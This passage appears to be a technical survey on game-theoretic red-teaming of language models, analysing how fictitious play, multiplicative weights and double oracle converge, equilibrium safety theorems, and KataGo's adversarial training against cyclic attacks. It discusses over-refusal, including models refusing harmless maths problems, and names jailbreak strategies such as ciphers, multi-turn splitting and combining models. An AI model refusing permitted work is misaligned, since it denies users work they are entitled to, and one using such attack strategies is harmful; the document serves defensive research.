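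Over 15 rounds, the combined exploitability of the two populations fell from 6.2 to about 0.8, in units of the toxicity score. Starting from 6.2 at round 1, a t^(-1/2) rate would give 1.6 at round 15 and a 1/t rate would give 0.4. The result lies between them, but two data points are too few to determine the rate. The true exploitability may also be higher than measured, since no one can compute an exact best response to a language model. The success rate of human-written opening prompts fell from 52% to 1%, while attacks later in the conversation still worked about 10% of the time.

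Ma and colleagues also trained a defender without a population, against one fixed attacker, until it converged. Its average toxicity score (negative scores are safe) was −9.65 against that attacker but +7.43 against an attacker from the population. Similarly, an attacker trained against one fixed defender scored +10.02 against that defender but −6.90 against one from the population. A developer who tests a model only against the attacker it trained with could therefore stop training far too early.

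### When both sides can lose

Robinson's theorem requires strictly opposed payoffs. Ma and colleagues met this condition by giving the defender the negative of the attacker's reward. But a model can avoid harm by refusing everything, so developers usually reward helpfulness as well. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that safety training is inherently non-zero-sum, partly for this reason. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* proves its safety guarantee for a zero-sum game but then adds rewards for conversational quality, so it has to define separately how far the guarantee still applies.

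Wang and colleagues describe ARLAS as zero-sum, but one of its three outcomes is bad for both players.

| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private information | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes its task | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails its task without a leak | −1 | −1 |

Fictitious play can fail in a game with exactly these three outcomes. Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, showed in 1964 that play can circle the only equilibrium forever without approaching it. A standard version of his game, which *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) sets out, looks like this in terms of attacks and defences:

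| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard against 1 | Defender wins | Attacker wins | Both lose |
| Guard against 2 | Both lose | Defender wins | Attacker wins |
| Guard against 3 | Attacker wins | Both lose | Defender wins |

In equilibrium, both players use each action a third of the time. Suppose they both open with action 1 and break ties in favour of the lower number. Successive pairs of actions then last 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 17, 26, 39 and 58 rounds. Eventually, each pair lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) confirmed this exponential growth by simulation from Shapley's starting point.

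In matching pennies, each run of the same pair of actions lasts one round longer than the run before it, so each new run makes up a smaller share of the history. In Shapley's game, the newest run always makes up about a third of the history, which is enough to keep moving the averages. After 107 rounds, the defender has guarded against attack 1 in 64% of rounds. After 251 rounds, that share has fallen to 27%, and the defender has guarded against attack 2 in 62% of rounds.

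This failure doesn't depend on finely balanced payoffs. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes play that starts near the equilibrium and spirals out to a cycle of six action pairs, and proves that cycles of this kind are stable. Play does converge from some starting points, according to *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022), which analyses Shapley's game as a combination of a zero-sum game and one in which both players want the same thing. Fictitious play always converges in each of those classes (*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, 2021), but may not converge in a combination of the two.

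Rewarding helpfulness doesn't always cause this problem. Suppose the defender's payoff is a(i, j) + h(i), where a(i, j) measures how well defence i resists attack j and h(i) is the defender's score on ordinary prompts that the attacker doesn't control. The attacker's payoff is −a(i, j), so the payoffs don't sum to zero. Subtracting h(i) from the attacker's payoff would make the game zero-sum without changing the attacker's choices, because h(i) is the same for every attack. Fictitious play therefore proceeds exactly as it would in that zero-sum game, and Robinson's theorem still applies.

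A developer can get close to this case by measuring helpfulness on a fixed set of harmless prompts. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, for example, takes its harmless training examples from a collection of school maths problems. The task reward in ARLAS is different because an attack can make the task fail.

That reward also gives the attacker in ARLAS no reason to look for attacks that only stop the agent from working, because the attacker gets −1 whether the agent completes its task or merely fails it. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium defender is guaranteed at least its equilibrium payoff against every opponent. That guarantee need not hold when the payoffs aren't opposed, so someone who only wants to disrupt the agent could do more damage than the training attacker tried to do.

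The loss function can create a similar mismatch. Image classifiers usually train on a smooth substitute for the number of errors. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) showed that this substitution removes all guarantees of robustness, so a small gap in the substitute loss need not mean that few attacks succeed. The paper proposed a method that gives the attacker and the defender different objectives, and it performed about as well as standard adversarial training.

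If a training game isn't equivalent to a zero-sum one, Robinson's theorem gives no upper bound on the number of rounds, and fictitious play may never converge. A different update rule might still work. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, found games in which players fail to coordinate if they remember everything, but succeed in the long run if they eventually forget the past and occasionally act at random.

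## When the defender sees the prompt before answering

In the attacker-defender game used so far, the developer prepares for one kind of attack before knowing which will come. The developer's best strategy is therefore to randomise, and even then half of all attacks succeed. But a language model reads the prompt before it answers, so it can use one defence against role-play and another against coded requests.

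Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, work through this change in matching pennies. If the second player sees the first player's move, the second player can win every time without randomising. A strategy for the second player is now a rule that gives a reply to each possible first move. With two attacks and two defences, the defender has four such rules:

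| Defender's rule | Role-play attack | Coded attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the role-play defence | 1 | 0 |
| Always use the code defence | 0 | 1 |
| Use the defence that matches the prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Use the defence that doesn't match | 0 | 0 |

The value of the game rises from 1/2 to 1, because the matching rule resists both attacks. A single model can therefore be an optimal defender. But the defender has many more strategies to choose from, since N prompts with two possible answers each give 2^N rules.

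### Two theorems about the endpoint

*MAGIC* models red-teaming as a sequential game. The attacker chooses a prompt, the defender sees it and chooses a response, and each player receives a reward. A response counts as safe if the defender's reward for it is at least zero. The paper's solution concept is subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that meets two conditions:

- for every possible prompt, the defender's responses maximise its expected reward;
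- the attacker's prompts maximise the attacker's expected reward, given how that defender responds.

An ordinary Nash equilibrium is less strict, because it barely restricts responses to prompts the attacker never sends. Apt and Simon describe backward induction, which finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium by working back from the last move. Here it would pick the defender's best response to each prompt, then the prompt that leaves the attacker best off. This takes a single pass through the prompts and no repeated play, but nobody can list every prompt a language model might receive.

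The theorem in *MAGIC* is that in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, every response the defender might give is safe, whatever the prompt. The proof assumes that each prompt has a refusal or other fallback with a reward of at least zero, and that some response attains the highest available reward. If the defender sometimes gave a response that scored below the highest, it could do better by always giving the best one. Every response it gives must therefore earn the highest reward, which is at least zero because of the fallback.

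This proof doesn't use the attacker's condition. A defender that responds optimally to every prompt is safe against any attacker, and the attacker is useful only for finding prompts that the defender doesn't yet handle well.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, which introduced the Self-RedTeam method, proves a similar theorem for an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe response, between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and 0 for a refusal. Suppose the equilibrium defender answered some prompt unsafely. An attacker who always sent that prompt would leave the defender with −1, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But a defender that refused everything would earn at least 0 against the same attacker, so the original defender was not playing a best response and could not have been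 at equilibrium.

If the defender's responses are random, this argument shows only that the expected reward is at least zero, as *MAGIC* points out. Suppose the best response to prompt A is a refusal worth 0, while prompt B has a helpful answer worth 1 and an unsafe answer worth −1. The attacker always sends A, and the defender refuses. If the defender would answer B helpfully 90% of the time and unsafely 10% of the time, its expected reward on B is 0.8, so the attacker has no reason to switch. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet someone who sent B ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because it requires the defender to respond optimally to B as well.

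Both theorems depend on the reward for refusing. If a refusal scored lower than an unsafe answer, the defender's best response to some prompts could be unsafe. In *MAGIC*, the defender gains or loses one point for the safety of its response and half a point for whether it was right to refuse:

| Defender's response | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Answers safely | 0.5 | 1.5 |
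| Answers unsafely | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Every safe response earns a positive reward, so the theorem's assumption holds. Refusing a harmless request also earns 0.5, so a defender that refused everything would count as safe, although it would not be at equilibrium. Even a defender that maximises this reward may often refuse when it is unsure whether a request is harmful. If complying with a harmful request always produces an unsafe answer, refusing earns more on average than complying whenever the request has more than a 25% chance of being harmful.

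The fallback can be safe information on a related subject instead of a refusal, which is how Paulus and colleagues want their defender to deflect harmful requests.

The Self-RedTeam paper deals with over-refusal by restricting the game to defenders that don't refuse harmless requests, and states that the theorem still applies unchanged. However, its proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the restriction excludes. We can repair the argument by comparing the equilibrium defender with one that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones safely. This works only if the permitted defenders include one that can tell the two kinds of request apart and respond this way.

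In both papers, "safe" also means safe according to the reward model that scores the responses, so the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that fool the reward model.

Neither theorem gives a number of rounds. The Self-RedTeam paper describes its result as a property of an equilibrium, "not a guarantee of convergence to one". Its co-author Natasha Jaques said in a talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025), that the defender is fully safe if the game converges. *MAGIC* calls an exact equilibrium generally intractable for language models, so its training method only approximates one by alternately freezing one player and training the other. While the attacker is frozen, the defender learns only from that attacker's prompts, whereas the theorem requires a best response to every prompt.

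### One new attack per round

A small example shows how long it could take to cover every prompt. Suppose there are N prompts, and the model can answer each one safely (payoff 1) or unsafely (payoff 0). The original model answers all of them unsafely. In each round, the attacker finds the prompt that works best against the average of all models trained so far. The developer then trains a new model on every prompt found so far. For now, assume that training on a prompt changes only the answer to that prompt.

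While any prompts remain unseen, the attacker chooses one of them, because every past model answers those unsafely. Each round therefore fixes exactly one prompt, and the latest model is safe on all N prompts after N rounds.

The averaged defender takes much longer. The prompt found in round N still works against the first N − 1 models. If the developer picks one of the t past models at random for each conversation, that prompt succeeds with probability (N − 1)/t. The attacker's exploitability is always zero, because no attack mixture can keep the best defender's payoff below 1, the value of the game. The duality gap is therefore (N − 1)/t from round N onward, and reducing it to ε takes (N − 1)/ε rounds.

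With 1,000 prompts, training goes as follows:

| Round | Prompts the latest model answers unsafely | Latest model's exploitability | Averaged defender's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 1 | 1 |
| 900 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 999 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 99,900 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

After 900 rounds, a randomly chosen prompt succeeds only 10% of the time, but an attacker who can find the remaining prompts succeeds every time. A test on random prompts would show steady progress even though the worst case wouldn't improve until the last prompt was fixed.

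The gap eventually shrinks like 1/t, faster than the t^(-1/2) rate in Karlin's conjecture. But the leading constant is N − 1, so the number of rounds needed grows with N. A gap of exactly t^(-1/2) would reach 0.01 in 10,000 rounds, about a tenth as many as in this example. Any bound of the form C t^(-1/2) that holds for this game from the first round needs a C of at least √(N − 1), because the gap is still 1 in round N − 1.

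Robinson's bound greatly overestimates the number of rounds needed, even for a short list of prompts. Ten prompts give the defender 1,024 rules, so the exponent in Robinson's rate is 1/1,032. Even with a constant of 1, the bound for a gap of 0.1 is 10^1032 rounds. The averaged defender reaches that gap in 90 rounds, and the latest model is safe after ten.

In this example, unlike in the original two-type game, a developer should deploy the latest model instead of the average, because one rule now resists every attack and each new attack reveals another part of that rule.

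### Generalisation as a tie-breaking rule

After the attacker has found k prompts, a best response to past attacks must be safe on those k. Its answers to the other N − k make no difference, because no past attack used them, so 2^(N−k) rules tie as best responses. They range from one that is unsafe on every unseen prompt to one that is safe everywhere. Fictitious play doesn't specify which to choose. In practice, the way the model generalises from its training data determines which rule it learns.

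The example above assumed the least helpful rule, in which the model stays unsafe on every prompt it hasn't trained on. In an intermediate case, each fix also makes safe a fixed share of the prompts that are still unsafe, rounded up to a whole prompt, and later training never undoes these gains. At the other extreme, a single round of training could make the model safe on all unseen prompts by default.

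| Unsafe prompts covered by each fix | Rounds until the latest model is safe, N = 1,000 | The same, N = 1 million | Rounds until the averaged defender's gap is 0.01, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one found | 1,000 | 1 million | 99,900 |
| 10% of those remaining | 50 | 115 | 4,900 |
| Half of those remaining | 10 | 20 | 900 |
| All of them | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each fix covers a fixed share of the remaining prompts, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of N. Multiplying the number of prompts by 1,000 adds 65 rounds when the share is 10%, and 10 rounds when it is half. For a given N, the payoff matrix is the same in every row, so predicting the number of rounds also requires knowing how the model generalises.

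The gap shrinks like 1/t in each of the first three rows, and tie-breaking changes the constant, whereas in Daskalakis and Pan's identity game it changed the exponent of the rate.

Real models can break these ties differently even after identical safety training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models given the same alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

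The choice of training examples also affects how well a fix generalizes. Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a misalignment test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training on documents about the principles the model should follow, together with stories about AIs behaving well, had effects that carried over to unfamiliar situations. A developer who tests a fix only on prompts like those in training will overestimate how well it generalizes.

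A single fix is most likely to cover many attacks when they share a method. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested defences against six jailbreaking strategies, such as writing a harmful request in a cipher. For each strategy, a language model took a single successful example and generated 1,000 similar attacks. The researchers then trained a classifier on these attacks to screen prompts before they reach the chatbot. Attack success fell by an average of 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on unseen variants, such as Morse code where the examples had used a Caesar cipher.

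These results don't show that a fix covers a fixed share of all remaining attacks, because the tests contained no entirely new strategies. If 1,000 prompts fall into 20 families and each fix covers all of one family and nothing else, training takes 20 rounds, and twice as many families would take twice as many rounds. The logarithmic count would apply only if a fix for one strategy also helped against others.

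### Over-refusal

Safety by default works well in the example because every prompt has the same right answer. Real models also receive harmless requests, and in the Self-RedTeam game the attacker can score by getting the defender to refuse one. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 prompts are harmless, and the model refuses everything it hasn't trained on. It makes no unsafe mistakes, but it wrongly refuses the 500 harmless prompts. If each fix covers one prompt, correcting these refusals takes 500 rounds.

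More generally, the number of rounds without generalisation is the number of prompts on which the model's default answer is wrong. If any pattern of right answers is possible, then for every default, some pattern makes it wrong on all N prompts. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) proved a general version of this limit in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, showing that the number of calls to a perfect attacker must, in the worst case, be at least proportional to the Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on a learner, even when some rule in the learner's class gets every answer right. For the class of all 2^N rules, it equals N.

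Refusals spread to harmless requests in practice. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took harmful training requests and removed only the harmful part. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. After they trained a version of Llama 3 only on refusals of the harmful requests, it refused all the harmless versions and 96% of loose paraphrases that left out many of the original details.

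Even with ordinary harmless instructions added to the training data, the model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, compared with none before safety training. When Xue and colleagues instead used 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful ones, the model refused only 1% of the maths problems. But its attack success rate on one harmful-request test was 8.0%, compared with 1.4% for the model that refused most of the maths problems.

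A high refusal rate is also poor evidence that a model is safe by default. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless prompts and still complied with 12% of harmful ones.

Some prompts have no single right answer, because the same words could come from a user with good or bad intentions. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that models need to consider the unsafe readings of such a prompt without letting them determine the final response. A matrix that marks every answer as right or wrong can't represent this problem.

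### Fixes that interfere and attacks that combine

The example also assumes that a fix lasts. A true best response to past attacks would be safe on all of them, but a training run may improve one answer and damage another. If each new fix has a probability q of undoing an old one, the developer gains an average of 1 − q prompts per round, net. Covering N prompts then takes about N/(1 − q) rounds. With 1,000 prompts, a q of 1/2 raises the total from 1,000 rounds to 2,000. As q approaches 1, the expected number of rounds grows without limit.

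Conflicting objectives could cause this kind of interference. *MAGIC* trains its attacker and defender as separate models for a related reason, arguing that a single model playing both roles receives opposing updates to the same parameters.

Finally, the example treats each prompt as a separate attack. A real attacker can spread a request over several messages, so the defender needs a safe response to each possible conversation. With 1,000 possible messages at each of five turns, there are 10^15 possible sequences. The defender can't fix each one separately, so it matters even more how many sequences each fix covers.

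An attacker can also split a task into parts that each look harmless. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones et al., 2025) showed that attackers could produce vulnerable code and manipulative tweets at much higher rates by combining models than with either one alone. Because no single output has to be malicious, a defender could answer all N prompts safely, reach a gap of zero in the example, and still help someone carry out a harmful task.

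## Round limits that hold for any method trained on found attacks

The slow convergence in Abernethy and colleagues' games is a limit only on fictitious play, which always chooses the action with the best record, even if another is almost as good. A player who spreads its choices over all the actions with good records converges at a guaranteed rate in every zero-sum game, including these games. To show that red-teaming needs many rounds under any update rule, we would need a lower bound that covers a whole class of methods.

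### Multiplicative weights

The standard way to spread choices is called multiplicative weights, or Hedge. The defender starts by giving each of its n defences a weight of 1. Each round then has three steps:

1. The defender mixes its defences in proportion to their weights.
2. The attacker sends the best attack against that mixture.
3. The defender multiplies the weight of every defence that this attack beats by e^(−η), where η is a fixed step size.

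The convergence proof compares the total weight W with the weight of the best single defence. Let L be the mixture's total expected number of failures over T rounds, and L* the number for the best single defence. The total weight starts at n and shrinks as the mixture fails, so that after T rounds

ln W ≤ ln n − ηL + η²T/8.

The total can't be smaller than the best defence's own weight, so ln W ≥ −ηL*. Combining the two inequalities gives

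L − L* ≤ ln(n)/η + ηT/8.

The left side is the defender's regret, the number of failures it would have avoided by using the best single defence throughout. The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln(n)/T), where it equals √(T ln(n)/2).

Because the attacker best-responds in every round, the defender's average mixture does at least as well against its worst attack as the defender did during play. No single defence would have improved on that record by more than the regret. The duality gap of the two averages is therefore at most the regret divided by T, and it falls to ε after

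T = ln(n)/(2ε²) rounds.

With a million defences and a target gap of 0.05, this is about 2,800 rounds. The step size is then 0.2, so each failure reduces a defence's weight by 18%. If the attacker also uses multiplicative weights, over a million attacks, the two regrets add up and the count rises to about 11,000. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) states the rate as log(n)/ε² without a constant, which would give 5,500 rounds.

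Multiplying the number of defences by a thousand would add only 1,400 rounds, and the number of attacks has no effect if the attacker best-responds. Multiplicative weights is also guaranteed to reach a gap of 0.01 within 21,700 rounds in the 76-action game where fictitious play's gap shrinks only as t^(-1/8), with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

But the defender has to test every defence against every new attack, or 2.8 billion tests in the example with a million defences. A developer could do this with a short list of stored models. With 20 models, it takes 600 rounds to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05. After nine rounds, the number in the Go experiment, the gap is only guaranteed to be at most 0.41. The guarantee also covers only how the mixture compares with those 20 models. If the same attack beats all of them, the gap can be zero even though that attack always succeeds.

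### Optimistic methods

Multiplicative weights limits a player's regret against any sequence of opposing moves. If both players change their mixtures gradually, each can predict the other's next move from the last one. Optimistic methods therefore give extra weight to the opponent's latest move, and their gap can shrink at a rate of 1/t.

Soleymani and Piliouras proved that their method keeps a player's regret in a two-player game at or below 96√2 (2 + ln n), however long play lasts. In a zero-sum game, the gap after t rounds is therefore at most about 272(2 + ln n)/t. The table below compares the guarantees for a million actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1.

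| Method | Rounds for a gap of 0.05 | Rounds for 0.01 | Rounds for 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights against a best-responding attacker | 2,800 | 69,000 | 6.9 million |
| Multiplicative weights for both players | 11,000 | 276,000 | 27.6 million |
| Optimistic method of Soleymani and Piliouras | 86,000 | 429,000 | 4.3 million |

The optimistic method has the best exponent but the worst guarantee at a gap of 0.05. Few developers would need a gap small enough to reverse that order.

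In optimistic fictitious play, each player best-responds to the opponent's history with the latest action counted twice. In the attacker-defender game, with ties again going to role-play, the defender repeats R, R, E, E and the attacker repeats R, E, E, R. Both players' average strategies are exactly optimal after round 4. The gap never exceeds 1/t, so it stays at or below 0.01 from round 100, whereas ordinary fictitious play first reaches 0.01 at round 5,000.

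*Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves a 1/t rate for optimistic fictitious play in games with two actions per player and a unique equilibrium in which both players mix, however the players break ties. For larger games it has only experiments, such as 10,000 steps on the 15-action identity game, in which regret stayed roughly constant. The paper also proves that taking turns, as most red-teaming loops do, does not achieve the same rate without optimism. In matching pennies, the regret of alternating fictitious play grows at least as fast as √t from almost every starting point.

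The almost greedy variant of Markakis and Santorinaios also has a 1/t rate, but they could not bound its constant. In their experiments on random games with 50 and 500 actions, the gap after t rounds was roughly n/t, where n is the number of actions. If that pattern continued, a game with a million actions would take 20 million rounds to reach a gap of 0.05. Each round also takes about 50 search steps to find the weight for the new action that gives the smallest gap, and each step compares best responses. This takes little computation when the payoffs are in a table, and the variant reached a gap of 0.0001 in about 4 seconds, compared with 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play. If each best response required training a new attacker, one round could take as much computation as dozens of ordinary ones.

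### Searching without a full list

A red team can't score every possible prompt, so it uses a search procedure that returns a strong attack. Theorists idealise this procedure as a best-response oracle, a subroutine that returns a best response to any given mixture. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) proved that any algorithm using such oracles can need time of order √N/log³N to approximate the value of a game with N actions per player, even to within 1/4.

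In their hard game, each action is a string of d bits, so N is 2^d. A hidden function gives every string a height, with a single peak, and from any other string, flipping some bit leads higher. Each player chooses a string, and the higher string wins. If both choose the peak, the payoff is 1/4 when its height is even and 3/4 when it is odd. This payoff is the value of the game, so an algorithm can't estimate it without finding out whether the peak's height is even or odd.

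The oracle checks only the strings in the opponent's mixture and those one bit away from them, and returns the highest. This is a correct best response because it beats everything in the mixture, but it may be only one step further up the slope. Earlier work by Aldous and Aaronson showed that any search for the answer must look up about 2^(d/2)/d² heights. Each string the algorithm handles gives it at most d + 1 heights, so it must handle about 2^(d/2)/d³ strings.

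The theorem limits the number of strings an algorithm handles, not the number of oracle calls, since a single call with a mixture of all N strings would return the peak. But if a method builds its mixtures only from actions the oracles have already returned, it gains at most one new string per player in each round, so the bound also applies to rounds.

If we set the unknown constant to 1 and take logarithms to base 2, the bound is below one string for a million actions, about 16 for 10^12 actions, and 10^23 for the 10^60 twenty-word prompts. A red team that found thousands of attacks per round would still need about 10^20 rounds. However, Hazan and Koren assume nothing about how the actions' payoffs relate to one another. They note that with enough structure, such as linear losses, the time needed often grows only with a power of log N. A model that learns to resist many prompts from one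 example relies on structure of some kind. The theorem therefore rules out a fast guarantee for arbitrary prompts, but it doesn't show that a model that generalises needs 10^20 rounds.

### When each improvement is small

The hard game also depends on an oracle that breaks ties unhelpfully. Every string higher than those in the mixture, including the peak, is an equally good best response, but the oracle always returns a nearby one. If it chose at random among all the higher strings, each choice would on average halve the number of strings still above it, and play would reach the peak after a number of rounds proportional to log N.

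Zhang and Sandholm built a game in which even a unique best response makes little progress. Each player picks a number from 0 to n − 1, and the player with the larger number wins 1 point, or 2 if the numbers differ by exactly one. A best response is therefore never more than one above the largest number in the opponent's mixture. Double oracle climbs by at most one per round, even though at equilibrium both players just choose the largest number. With 2^20 numbers and a random start, it needs about 350,000 rounds on average.

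Their other example is a game in which one player picks a string of k bits and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium uses all 2^k strings, so double oracle takes exponentially many rounds to find one. But after 20 rounds neither player can gain more than 0.1 by switching strategies, however long the strings are. A developer who can accept an approximate equilibrium should therefore discount any lower bound that applies only to exact equilibria.

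Zhang and Sandholm observe that in practice double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games. Their number game is slow because it rewards beating an opponent narrowly more than beating them by a wide margin. An attacker rewarded only for success or failure gains nothing extra from a narrow win, but progress could still be slow if its search tended to return small variations on known attacks.

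Random noise can prevent the slow climb. *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games* (Dziwoki and Horčík, 2026) studies oracles that add a random amount to every action's payoff before picking the best. In the number game without the bonus, all larger numbers tie, so small noise picks one of them at random. The paper proves that double oracle then needs at most 1 + 4 ln n rounds on average for n numbers, or about 56 for a million. With the bonus, the expected count is also logarithmic, because noise often makes the oracle skip ahead.

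They also applied noise to fictitious play. With noise from the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing each action is exactly its share under multiplicative weights. After

T = (2 + √(2 ln n))²/ε²

rounds, the gap is at most ε with a probability of at least one half, and a player who misses the target can start again. For a million actions and a gap of 0.05, T is about 21,000. The noise has a scale of about 14 payoff points in this example, so an action whose total is 14 points behind another's is chosen about 37% as often.

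This doesn't contradict Hazan and Koren, because the oracle must add noise to all n actions, which takes time proportional to n. When actions are made of parts, such as the edges of a path, the oracle can add noise to the parts instead. In one of Dziwoki and Horčík's experiments, a player looks for the shortest path across a grid while the opponent lengthens one edge. Adding noise to the edge lengths reduced the number of rounds, but noise did not help in random games.

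A language model that samples its attacks already adds some randomness without listing every prompt. If training made each attack's probability grow exponentially with its past success, the sampling would resemble the Gumbel version. This is a reason for red teams to draw from the whole range of successful attacks, not just close variants of the last one.

### How many attacks a mixture needs

Counting attacks gives a simpler limit. If a method adds one attack per round, its attack mixture contains at most t different attacks after t rounds. If every near-optimal mixture contains at least s different attacks, the method needs at least s rounds to reach one.

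Suppose the payoffs are random, so that each defence resists each attack with probability about one half. If we draw 100 attacks and test a million defences on them, the luckiest defence will resist about three-quarters, although it is no better than the others on attacks in general. A defender who trained on those 100 attacks would choose that defence and overestimate its safety. With n defences and s attacks, this error is about √(ln(n)/(2s)), so an error of 0.05 again requires about 2,800 attacks.

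Klein and Young proved in *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* that choosing and weighting the attacks more cleverly can't avoid this in large random games. Any near-optimal mixture needs on the order of log(n)/ε² attacks, until that number reaches roughly the square root of n. For a million defences, the proved minimum therefore stops growing at around 1,000 attacks, apart from an unknown constant factor. *Approximate Equilibria in Games with Few Players* (2008) credits Althöfer and Lipton and colleagues with proving that log(n)/ε² actions are always enough.

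Among methods that add one attack at a time, multiplicative weights against a best-responding attacker therefore takes about as few rounds as possible, within the range where the two bounds match. The argument also limits the optimistic and almost greedy versions of fictitious play, which add one action per player at each step. If their gap in these random games is at most C/t from the first round, C must grow at least roughly as the fourth root of the number of actions, n, so it cannot grow only like log n.

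The counting argument sets a minimum number of attacks but not a minimum number of rounds, since real rounds add many attacks at once. Three rounds with 1,000 different attacks each would supply more than 2,800. Even one round would be enough if the red team could draw that many attacks from the optimal mixture, but it doesn't know that mixture.

The limit also disappears on the defender's side when one model can resist every attack, as in the previous section's example with N prompts.

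### Unlimited prompts

Once prompts can have any length, there is no finite number of attacks to put into a bound, and rules for answering them are unlimited too. Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, replace the number of actions with measures of the game's complexity. One of these, the threshold dimension, is the length of the longest arms race of the following form:

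| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Defence 2 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Defence 3 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

Each attack beats the current defence and all earlier ones, and each new defence stops every attack found before it. The threshold dimension is the largest m for which an m-by-m table of attacks and defences follows this pattern.

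The dimension can be small even when there are infinitely many prompts. If every prompt belongs to one of ten topics and a filter can block any combination of topics, the dimension is ten. If a filter instead blocks every prompt that scores above an adjustable cut-off on a continuous scale, the dimension is infinite, because the attacker can always go just below the cut-off and the developer can always lower it a little further.

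When some defence in the class handles every prompt correctly, the algorithm of Assos and colleagues resembles ordinary red-teaming. It repeatedly asks an oracle for a model that is right on every example found so far. It keeps all these models and takes a weighted vote among them on each new prompt, updating the weights with the multiplicative weights method. The vote is wrong at most about 4^m times in total, however many prompts exist. The theorem is useful because this limit is finite, but the limit can be much higher than a simpler method needs. For the ten-topic filter it is about a million mistakes, while a developer who blocked each topic after its first successful attack would make at most ten.

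If no single defence is perfect, the players take turns in a variant of double oracle. On each turn, a player adds enough actions to move the value of the current small game in its favour by about ε, and play stops when neither player can do so. Play must eventually stop, because endless play would produce an arms race of unlimited length between mixtures, which a finite dimension rules out.

The number of oracle calls can be exponential in d/ε², where d is a related measure that equals the Littlestone dimension from the previous section when the game is win-or-lose. With d = 10, ε = 0.1 and an unknown constant set to 1, the bound is about 10^434 calls. Assos and colleagues say the algorithm often stops far sooner, but Hazan and Koren's lower bound means exponential growth with d is unavoidable in the worst case.

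For a finite class of defences, the Littlestone dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of their number. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can take at most 2^(16 billion) forms, so its dimension is at most 16 billion. Even for an optimal learner, this bound guarantees only that it makes at most 16 billion mistakes, which is too many to be useful as a training budget.

A useful bound would have to depend on how many separate weaknesses a trained model has and how many of them each batch of attacks exposes. With the ten-topic filter, a batch with one attack on every topic would let the developer fix all ten weaknesses in a single round, while a batch of 10,000 attacks on the same topic would let them fix only one.

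## Experiments that count separate rounds

Only experiments can show how many separate weaknesses a model has and how many one round removes. The Go study by Tseng and colleagues is especially useful because it tested the final program against new adversaries. After nine rounds, the program beat the adversaries it had trained against but still lost to newly trained ones.

### Nine rounds of Go

The program was KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. It picks moves using a neural network and a search, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. It plays at a superhuman level with roughly 64 or more visits per move.

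The adversary from earlier research won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by using a cyclic attack. The adversary lets KataGo build a chain of stones that loops around a small group of the adversary's stones, then slowly surrounds the chain from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until the chain is lost. Amateurs easily avoid this attack and beat the adversary.

The program played 18% of its games against the latest adversary, but each game against itself produced twice as much training data on move choice, so the adversary's share of that data was about 10%. In earlier trials, shares of at least 20% often weakened the program's ordinary play, and shares of 5% or less slowed its learning.

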